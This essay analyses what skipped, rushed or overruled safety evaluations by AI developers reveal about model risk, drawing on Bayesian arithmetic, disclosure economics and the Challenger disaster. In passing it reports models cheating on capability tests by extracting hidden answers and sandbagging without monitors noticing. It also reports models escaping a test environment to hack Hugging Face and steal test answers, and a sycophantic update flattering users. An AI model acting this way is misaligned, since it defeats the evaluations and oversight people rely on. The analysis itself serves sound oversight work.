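| Groups that try in a year | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Added chance of success (percentage points) | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Expected added harm per year | $125,000 | $4 million | $80 million |

The high estimate is 640 times the low one, which exaggerates the uncertainty because the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the analyst is 90% sure of each range, the errors are unrelated, and each input is lognormal (the usual assumption for multiplied quantities), the 90% range for the total is roughly $600,000 to $17 million. The least certain input is the added chance of success, which is the one that capability tests can help narrow.

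If the company publishes the weights instead, nearly every group that tries can remove the safeguards, so the middle estimate rises from $4 million a year to about $40 million. The difference grows if the company discovers after three months that the model is too dangerous. It can withdraw the hosted version after about $1 million of expected harm, but the downloaded version stays in use. If attackers find it useful for three years, the expected harm is about $120 million.

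An average suits harms that are fairly common and limited in size, but it is less informative about catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths averages out at one death, and nobody can measure a chance that small to within a factor of ten. For such a risk, it is better to give the probability and the size separately, with a range for each.

### The case for starting with the model

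The strongest reason to make this estimate first is that harm comes from models, and a release can be dangerous without breaking any rule. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for hacking, the top level in its framework. OpenAI announced the rating, strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Even if OpenAI followed its process perfectly, that release deserved much closer attention than WizardLM-2's.

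Many of the clearest breaches involve fairly weak models, such as WizardLM-2 and Grok Code Fast 1. A watchdog that ranked cases by how plainly the company broke its rule would put both above Astra. Outside experts have limited time, and a rough estimate of release risk is a better guide to where they should spend it.

I find this persuasive as advice about where to look first, but it is harder to follow when the missing step is the capability test. Someone estimating the risk then has to rely on tests of a different version or tests that the developer rushed.

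### When the tested system isn't the released one

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises a Washington Post report based on three unnamed sources, the company fitted its new tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet its leaders' launch date. It had invited staff to the launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process", one source said. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that a spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

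Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch was less troubled by the hurry than many critics. Stein-Perlman argued that a developer needn't test the final model at all if it has tested a recent version and its tests have a large enough safety buffer. A safety buffer is the gap between the level at which a test raises the alarm and the level at which the model would be dangerous. Suppose danger begins at 80 on some scale and the developer sets its alarm at 60. If a late version scores 55, the finished model would have to be 25 points better to be dangerous. The developer can skip the final test as long as

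tested score + later improvement + measurement error < dangerous level

The argument fails if the developer's plan relied on testing the final model. A developer that expects to test the final model may set its alarm at 80, with no buffer. If a late version then scores 79, a small improvement before release would make the model dangerous without setting off the alarm. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI's framework at the time relied on final tests and that Anthropic's relied on a buffer, so the same shortcut would have been worse at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman later added that OpenAI's wording might be ambiguous and that the point was mostly moot for GPT-4o, because OpenAI claimed to have tested that model and not an earlier version. Stein-Perlman still objected to the rushed tests and the unpublished results.

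GPT-4o probably added little risk. OpenAI said at launch that the model didn't score above Medium in any category, and its framework allowed the release of models rated Medium or below. OpenAI published the details on 8 August in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). METR and Apollo Research also tested the model, but only after the launch, so their results couldn't have influenced the decision to release it. A forum post about the card, *GPT-4o system card*, quotes Apollo's view that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. A comment below it quotes METR's finding that the model seemed more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's earlier model, and slightly less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the post gives the Medium rating little weight because OpenAI had set the High threshold "alarmingly high". With a threshold that high, a model rated Medium could still be dangerous.

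OpenAI tested o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, for severe risks on a different version from the one it released on 5 December 2024. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2024), these tests used a near-final version, as did those by outside red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI ran other tests, such as those for disallowed content, on the release version. It considered the earlier results applicable to that version because the base model had not changed and later training had brought only incremental improvements, in following instructions and formatting answers.

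That is a safety-buffer argument, but following instructions is an important skill in these tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, noticed that the tested version often did worse than o1-preview, the model it was meant to replace. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had tested an earlier version that was worse at following instructions. In separate tests, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, because the model did things like misusing its tools. A version that made fewer of these mistakes might have scored a good deal higher.

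Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on the model's risks, when a decision about safety needs an upper bound. The objection is correct, but OpenAI had rated the model Low for hacking and for autonomy, two levels below High, so it could have underestimated these risks considerably without the true rating being High. Mowshowitz thought the true rating might be Medium in more areas and would have been surprised if it were High. Most likely, o1 added little severe risk, though the estimate is more uncertain than OpenAI's system card implied.

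GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026 without publishing separate safety tests, raises the same problem. Parv Mahajan and a co-author had found the gap by accident when they spent $6,000 running biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. Pro did noticeably better, and they could find no published safety results to compare with theirs. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, they also report that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles, against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

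Pro may be the Thinking model plus software that makes several attempts and picks the best. If so, tests of Thinking can cover Pro, but only if OpenAI gave Thinking comparable computation or left a margin for Pro's extra capability. Some of OpenAI's later testing helps with this. For an update to GPT-5.6, it measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The critics of GPT-5.4 Pro's release were probably right that a catastrophe was highly unlikely, since OpenAI hosts the model behind its usual filters and can withdraw it. The missing tests mostly affect the top of the range of estimated risk.

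### How firm capability measurements are

Even a careful test of the right model may no longer give a usable number. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, in hours of work for a human expert. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

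The result depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. If it counts them as failures, which is its standard practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and several of the most informative long tasks have no data. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

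The test would have been poorly suited to measuring a strong model even if the model hadn't cheated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 of the test's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR still assessed the risk, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. These suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research, so METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement is useful, but it rests partly on the developer's figures, and METR had agreed to let OpenAI review the report before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review.

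Later tests have had similar problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to the maximum score on the tasks, so the estimate of its time horizon is rough. It is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. METR measures something different, so this result doesn't show a fall from Sol's 11 hours.

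In OpenAI's own hacking tests, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high, because the model could have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws.

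Low scores have also become less reassuring. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This test showed only what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

Events can also cast doubt on a low rating. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that Sol could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target without human help. In July 2026, as Fortune reported, Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal test answers. Experts told Fortune that the models might have crossed the line at which OpenAI's rules required it to pause their development. An estimate of Sol's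 risk that treated the rating as certain would have been too low, although the attack doesn't prove the rating was wrong, because the stronger model took part and Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target.

An estimate for the strongest models therefore has to allow for more ability than the tests showed. Harm also depends on who uses the model and what stops them, so a time horizon of 270 hours instead of 11 wouldn't make a model about 24 times as harmful. Analysts can often be more certain about whether the developer hosts the model, which safeguards it applies and how quickly it could withdraw the release. When the capability score is this uncertain, the estimate should rely more on those facts.

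## What a skipped, repeated or overruled test says about the model

Most estimates of a model's risk start from the developer's own tests. If the developer skipped a test, repeated it until the model passed or ignored a bad result, the estimate has to change, even though the model is the same. So even someone who cares only about the model's risk needs to know how the developer tested it. How much the estimate should change depends on how good the test was and why the developer departed from its plan.

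### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model then has about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 of 135), and a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance (10 of 865).

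The general formula is

chance of danger after the evidence = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × s)

where p is the chance of danger beforehand, d is how often the evidence turns up when a model is dangerous, and s is how often it turns up when a model is safe. The evidence can be a test result, but it can also be something the developer did, such as skipping the test.

| What happened | How often if dangerous (d) | How often if safe (s) | Chance of danger afterwards |
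|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed | 20% | 90% | 1.2% |
| The model passed within three tries | 49% | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| The developer skipped the test for an unrelated reason | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| The developer skipped the test, and does so more often with dangerous models | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| The model failed and the developer released it anyway | 80% | 10% | 30% |

An untested model is about four times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed, even when the developer had an innocent reason for skipping the test. A model released after failing the test is about 25 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed.

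The 30% figure holds if the developer would have released the model whatever caused the failure, perhaps because it had already announced the date. Suppose instead that the developer investigates each failure, then releases 80% of the safe models that failed but only 20% of the dangerous ones. It then releases 76 safe models and 8 dangerous ones, so the chance that a model released after a failed test is dangerous is just under 10%. This is a good reason to ask a developer why it overruled a result.

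The starting figure also matters, and it has to come from what people already know about the model's abilities, users and safeguards. WizardLM-2 was a modified version of a model that was already public, so a reasonable starting figure might have been 0.1%. Even a failed test would have raised that only to 0.8%. If a model starts at 30%, a pass lowers the figure to almost 9%, while a skipped test keeps it at 30% or higher unless the developer had good grounds for skipping it.

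### Reasons for skipping a test

A skipped test is bad news about a model only if developers skip tests more often when the model is dangerous. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls evidence neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. WizardLM-2's skipped test is fairly close to neutral, because the team forgot to run it, and people presumably forget to test safe and dangerous models about equally often.

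The hurry before GPT-4o's launch in 2024 was also close to neutral as evidence about the model, since OpenAI's leaders had reportedly set the date before testing began and weren't reacting to a bad result. But hurried testers miss things, and if the rush meant that a test caught 50% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a model that passed would have a 2.8% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.2%.

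A skipped test makes it more likely that a model is dangerous when the developer has some idea of what the test would show. Engineers who have used a model for weeks may suspect that it will fail, and a manager who hears this has a motive to skip the test. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. If developers skip the test for 40% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, they skip it for 115 models, of which 20 are dangerous, which is the 17% in the table.

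The same private knowledge can make a skipped test evidence that a model is safe, because developers may mostly skip tests they are confident a model would pass. If they skip the test for 10% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, the chance that a model with a skipped test is dangerous is 1.3%, about the same as for a model that passed.

Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI companies, so outsiders have to judge from the circumstances. A decision the developer made before the model existed reveals little about the model. OpenAI's habit of not publishing separate tests for its Pro versions was partly a decision of this kind. Dropping a planned test after seeing early results is much more suspicious, and the developer can answer the suspicion by publishing those results.

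### Repeated tests and stopping rules

A stopping rule determines when someone stops collecting evidence. Suppose a developer's rule is to rerun the test until the model passes, up to three tries. Nearly all safe models will pass, but so will 49% of dangerous ones. If the developer announces only that the model passed, the chance that it is dangerous is 2.5%, about twice what readers would infer from a pass on a single try. With up to ten tries, the chance is 4.5%. With no limit, every model eventually passes, so the announcement provides no evidence of safety.

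The developer can fix this by reporting every attempt. Readers then don't need to know the stopping rule. A model that passes the first time has the usual 1.2% chance of being dangerous. One that fails once and then passes has an 8.6% chance, and one that fails twice and then passes has a 43% chance.

These figures assume that the tries are independent. If a rerun always gives the same result, a developer can't turn a failure into a pass by repeating the test. A rerun may also be justified, for instance when the grading software broke.

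The developer often changes the model between tries. Retraining may remove the danger, or it may only teach the model to pass this particular test. Suppose a developer retrains every model that fails, this fixes half of the dangerous ones, and every retrained model then passes the original test. The retraining lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 15%, but passing the original test doesn't lower it further, because the models that are still dangerous pass too. Passing a new test of the same quality, which the developer had not trained against, would lower it to 3.7%.

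Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes nearly the reverse of retrying until the model passes. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in its training, including some without the safety training. It compiled the scores from all of them for its final assessment of dangerous abilities, and for many tests it reported the highest score. In the worked example, a developer that ran three independent tests and treated any flag as a failure could reduce the chance that a passing model is dangerous to 0.06%, but it would also fail 27% of safe models. Snapshots of one model are far from independent, so Anthropic's gain was smaller than this.

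A developer can also get a model through a test by changing the pass mark. In one trial, Anthropic had PhD-level experts use Opus 4.6 to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. The protocols averaged 6.6 critical errors, so the change did not affect this model's result. A later model whose users average three critical errors would trigger the warning only under the old threshold.

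### Weak tests

People who regard most breaches as paperwork errors can use the same arithmetic. If the test flags only 20% of dangerous models and still flags 10% of safe ones, it catches 10 of the 50 dangerous models in 1,000 and misses 40. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 4.5%, and a failure raises it only to 9.5%, so a developer that skips the test loses very little information. To catch those 10 dangerous models, the developer would also have to investigate 95 false alarms, and its staff might do more good by improving the safeguards.

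Some real tests are probably about this weak, perhaps including the one behind xAI's honesty limit. A test's result would be weaker evidence if models recognised the test and behaved better during it, because more of the dangerous ones would pass.

A test can also become weak as models improve. Anthropic designed many of its tests to rule danger out, reasoning that a model that can't do the simple version of a dangerous task can't do the real one. A low score on such a test is therefore reassuring, but a high score means little. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. It also exceeded most of the thresholds in the automated tests of AI research ability, and Anthropic concluded that these tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of danger. If a test flags every dangerous model but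 also 90% of safe ones, a flag raises the chance of danger only from 5% to 5.5%. Releasing a model after such a flag is much less serious than the 30% in the table would suggest.

This defence has limits. A developer rarely has known dangerous models to check a test on, so it can't be sure that the test is weak. The claim is more believable if the developer made it before the model failed. Weak tests can also add up. Passes on ten independent tests of the 20% kind would lower the chance of danger from 5% to 1.6%, nearly as far as one pass on the strong test, although about two-thirds of safe models would fail at least one of the ten. A developer would lose little by dropping any one of these tests, but that doesn't justify dropping all ten.

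If the missing test would have caught almost nothing, its absence is not a concern, but the model still has an estimated 5% chance of being dangerous. If that is too high for a release, the developer needs a better test or stronger safeguards.

### Unpublished results

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and withheld the result. Economists have argued that outsiders should assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller can't lie about the number but may say nothing, or say something vague such as "at least six".

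A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so, to get the best price. Buyers then know that any silent seller has 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 has a reason to speak up too, and so on down to one. Buyers can therefore conclude that a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. Grossman's result surprisingly applies even to a monopolist, because buyers who understand the seller's motives don't need a competitor's label for comparison.

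Milgrom reached the same conclusion with a model of a salesman who can hide any of his data about a product but can't falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything hidden is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

Applied to AI, the argument suggests that a developer with good safety results will publish them, so silence probably means the results were bad. If every developer ran the test in the worked example and published every pass, a model with no published result would have failed, and would have a 30% chance of being dangerous. xAI has not published how often Grok Code Fast 1 answers restricted biology and chemistry questions, and there is a case for reading that silence the same way.

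The argument depends on several conditions that often don't hold for AI developers. One is that buyers know the seller has the information. If half of developers never run the test, and the other half run it and publish only passes, most silent developers have no result to publish. Silence then raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 8%. Milgrom recognised this difficulty but assumed, in effect, that the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left the alternative for later work.

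Testing and publishing also have to be easy and safe. Grossman assumed that disclosure cost nothing, but a trial with human experts takes days of their time, and detailed results about weapons may be dangerous to publish. The system card for Opus 4.6 mentions a week of biological testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation but gives no results. National security is an obvious innocent explanation for leaving them out. When testing is expensive, silence is weaker evidence of bad results, and the best amount of testing is no longer clear. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), Milgrom asks whether sellers would then test and report too little or too much.

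The audience also has to notice what is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately, so they had good reason to keep quiet. A company that releases a model to millions of people can expect most of them never to look for a missing test.

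System cards present the opposite problem: too much information. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Similarly, a developer that runs hundreds of tests can put its best results in the summary. A safety framework helps because it lists in advance some results the developer has to report, and readers can check for those.

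Google's Deep Think update is a warning against inferring too much from a developer's silence about safety results. A strict reading of Grossman would have led people to expect bad results, but those Google eventually published were fairly reassuring.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 staff survey

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had stopped being useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Its framework required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals for any model that could. Anthropic asked the staff whether the model was more likely than not to become such a replacement within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it.

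Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers. It reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

The innocent explanation is that the five had misunderstood a difficult question. Several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Asking them what they meant was sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the original answers. It had not set how many worrying answers would count as crossing the threshold, but it expected a model that had crossed it to get many of them across most areas of the company's work. It also prepared a report on the model's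 sabotage risk, as the higher level would have required, so it had less to gain from changing the answers.

The worrying explanation is that Anthropic questioned only the answers it didn't want, which is like rerunning a test only when the model fails. If the five answers it questioned were all unreliable, then nearly a third of participants gave unreliable answers, and some of the eleven reassuring answers, which nobody checked, may have been unreliable too. The follow-up is also weak evidence if staff would have backed down in a conversation with their employer even when the model had crossed the threshold.

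METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds some details from material that Anthropic shared privately. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, so METR considered "none" inaccurate. After the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. The lowest chance staff could select on the form was "<50% chance", so someone who thought it was 45% would have chosen that too. Staff read in the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one table was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

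METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it based this view largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, so a reader could believe both that Anthropic was right to release the model and that its process was failing.

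A later survey gives another reason to doubt the method. Anthropic asked 18 staff a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up would have lowered the numbers but didn't do one this time. Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 staff had given worrying answers about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 did about Mythos. The samples are small and may have included different kinds of staff, but a survey that gives nearly the same result for two models of such different ability looks like a weak test.

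### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update got through the company's review. The update did well in automated tests, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares versions on a small share of users. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

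OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but employees gave reporters a harsher account. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team warned against the release and that managers approved it to prioritise engagement. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers overruled a specific warning rather than just a vague feeling.

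Either way, OpenAI gave the user results too much weight. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in an A/B test. Suppose users prefer 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of others, while expert testers complain about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of others. User approval is then weak evidence that an update is sycophantic. If 5% of updates are sycophantic, the testers' complaint raises the chance that this one is to 14%, and the users' approval raises it to 17%, provided the two are independent. The automated tests couldn't offset this evidence, because none of them measured sycophancy.

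Knowing that the update turned out badly can lead us to judge OpenAI too harshly, a mistake known as outcome bias. At a 17% risk, the update would still probably have been fine. It is also unclear whether OpenAI bypassed its process, since the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no published rule gave the expert testers a veto. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is the testers' impressions and the user results look good. With these invented rates, a strict version of that rule would stop 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of harmless ones.

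## What a bypass says about the developer's later releases

A skipped or overruled test can also change what we expect from models the developer hasn't built yet. In a February 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, the third of the company's safeguard levels. But Mowshowitz also thought the process behind the decision was breaking down and wasn't on track to produce the right answer for Opus 5.

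The complaint was that Anthropic's ways of measuring danger were getting worse as the danger got closer. Its automated tests of research ability were no longer useful, so it relied mainly on the staff survey. Mowshowitz argued that the survey's "more likely than not" question set too high a threshold, because a company trying to rule out an ability should worry even at a 10% chance. Outside testers had little time. The UK AI Security Institute had an early version of the model for three working days, and Apollo Research couldn't reach a formal assessment. Anthropic's account of the next level of biological danger, in which a model substantially helps a state's weapons programme, was still preliminary.

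When a politician asked why Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 at all, Anthropic's Sam Bowman replied that the company had studied it from more angles than any model in history. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but a weaker answer to Mowshowitz's prediction, because a stronger model will get past the same tests more easily.

*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* makes a similar prediction, though it otherwise treats the late document as a detail. Its author thinks getting easy things right is "predictive of getting the hard stuff right". Some people hope to make advanced AI safe by having AI systems do most of the safety research, with a few humans supervising. Those humans will be under at least as much time pressure as Anthropic's staff were in April, and will face much harder questions than whether a release to a few dozen companies counts as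 public.

The prediction is plausible if the easy and hard steps fail for the same reason, such as a rushed schedule or a checklist that nobody is responsible for. It is less plausible if staff neglect the easy steps because they think those steps are pointless. Someone who files a form late may still be careful about a step that obviously protects people.

### Comparing the bypass with the model

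A simple formula shows when a harmless breach should worry us more than the model. Suppose the developer will release several more models. Each has some chance of being dangerous before anyone checks it, and R is the sum of those chances. The developer's check stops a share c of dangerous models, but the developer skips the check for a share s of its releases. The expected number of dangerous models that reach the public is then

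R × (1 − c × (1 − s))

A developer that never skips the check lets through a share 1 − c of its dangerous models, and one that always skips it lets through all of them. If a bypass shows that s is higher than we thought by an amount d, the expected number of dangerous releases rises by d × c × R. If the current release has a chance r of being dangerous, the bypass matters more than the model when

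d × c × R > r

Suppose, using invented figures, that the current model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Seven more models follow, and the chance doubles each time, from 0.2% for the first to 12.8% for the seventh, so R, the sum of these seven chances, is 25.4%. The check catches 80% of dangerous models, and the bypass raises our estimate of the skipping rate by 25 percentage points. The bypass then adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 25.4%, or about 5.1 points, of risk from the later models, compared with 0.1 points for the current model.

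| Later releases | Added by the bypass | Risk of the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Danger doubles with each release | 5.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Danger doubles, but the check catches only 20% | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Danger doubles, but d halves with each release | 0.28 points | 0.1 points |
| Danger stays at 0.1% | 0.14 points | 0.1 points |

If danger stays flat, R is 0.7% and the bypass matters about as much as the current model. If it doubles, the bypass outweighs the current model after two more releases. The comparison would come out the same if every chance in the example were five times higher, because it depends on how much more dangerous the later models are than this one.

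Half of the 25.4% comes from the seventh release, which might be years away. By then the developer may have new managers and a new safety framework, so a bypass today is weaker evidence about that release than about the next release. The table's third row allows for this by setting d at 25 points for the next release and halving it for each release after that. The decline in d cancels the growing danger, and the bypass adds 0.28 points instead of 5.1.

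The formula also assumes that every dangerous release does equal harm. If later models could do ten times as much damage, the bypass matters ten times as much. It matters less if hospitals, banks and governments have better defences by then. In the flat case, the answer would reverse if later dangerous releases did a third less harm, and the bypass would matter less than the current model. The formula further assumes that the developer skips the check as often for safe models as for dangerous ones. A developer that skips it mainly when it expects a bad result releases dangerous models more often than the formula predicts.

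The same formula covers Mowshowitz's worry about Opus 5, which is mostly about c. If models outgrow the tests and c falls from 80% to 40%, a developer that never skips a check still adds 10.2 points of danger over the seven releases. That is twice what the bypass adds, and a critic who looks only for broken rules would miss it.

### How much one breach reveals

Nobody has measured d for AI developers, but we can use Bayes' rule to see what it depends on. Suppose one developer in five is careless and skips 50% of its checks, while the others skip 5% of theirs. We would expect a developer we know nothing about to skip 14% of its checks. If it skips one, the chance that it is careless rises from 20% to 71%, and we would expect it to skip 37% of its other checks. The difference, d, is 23 percentage points, close to the 25 in the example.

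How much a breach changes our expectations depends heavily on the developer's reputation. If we were already 90% sure that the developer was careless, the same breach would raise how often we expect it to skip safety processes by only 4 percentage points. The increase is small because the breach mostly confirms what we already believed, and the developer's later releases were worrying anyway.

The kind of breach also matters. Careful and careless teams may both forget a new approval step, so an honest mistake like the one in WizardLM-2's release reveals less about a developer than a decision to overrule a failed test. If Microsoft responded by making it impossible to upload a model without approval, its rate of skipping the step would have fallen, and d would be negative.

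With these figures, a developer that completes its next four checks after a bypass brings its expected rate of skipping back down to 12%, slightly below where it started. Outsiders can lower their estimate this way only if they can confirm that the developer completed the checks, and often they can't.

### Challenger and near misses

People who think that small breaches lead to disasters often cite the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions by then. According to Vice, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches, and a presidential commission later concluded that NASA managers had known since 1977 that the seals performed poorly in the cold.

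In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA came to accept the damage. When engineers first found an eroded seal, they treated it as a departure from the design. They analysed it, decided the joint had enough margin, and approved the next flight. The shuttle came back safely, so the next damaged seal seemed normal, and somewhat worse damage seemed acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

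The shuttle's 24 safe flights in a row were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 4% chance of losing the shuttle, there would still be a 38% chance of completing all 24. A developer that has skipped a test for five releases without causing any harm has even less evidence that skipping it is safe.

But Vaughan's account doesn't quite support the claim that breaches predict disasters. She expected to find managers breaking safety rules to stay on schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed NASA's procedures, including its procedures for waiving requirements. The standard had changed, and people complied with the new one. The closest parallel among AI developers is a company that follows its framework while its thresholds and tests get weaker. Mowshowitz saw something close to this at Anthropic. xAI's case is different because the company failed to meet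 its own honesty limit.

The Challenger case also has a selection problem, since Vaughan studied it because it ended in disaster. Organisations often accept small anomalies that never cause an accident, and researchers rarely study those. A single case can show how tolerated problems might lead to a disaster, but not how often they do.

Experiments give better evidence about how people react when a risky decision turns out well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. Short of time, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way. In a third, the spacecraft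 was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the loss.

In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was almost certain. They knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who had heard that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who hadn't. Both groups put the risk at 40%, but the near misses had made the first group more comfortable with it.

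*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin that found the same tendency in decisions about natural and industrial hazards. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that hadn't happened, but not if they saw it as one that had nearly happened.

These results suggest that a harmless bypass could lead to later ones, as well as being a sign of a careless developer. If a manager skips a test and the launch goes well, the manager may get a good review, and the test may seem less necessary next time. However, the experiments used invented missions with nothing real at stake, and they measured individuals' choices, not decisions a company makes after its lawyers and safety staff have argued about them. Many AI bypasses also aren't near misses, because luck had nothing to do with the outcome. WizardLM-2,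 for example, caused no harm mainly because it wasn't dangerous. Its developers could reasonably have concluded that this release was safe, but that wouldn't have justified skipping the next test.

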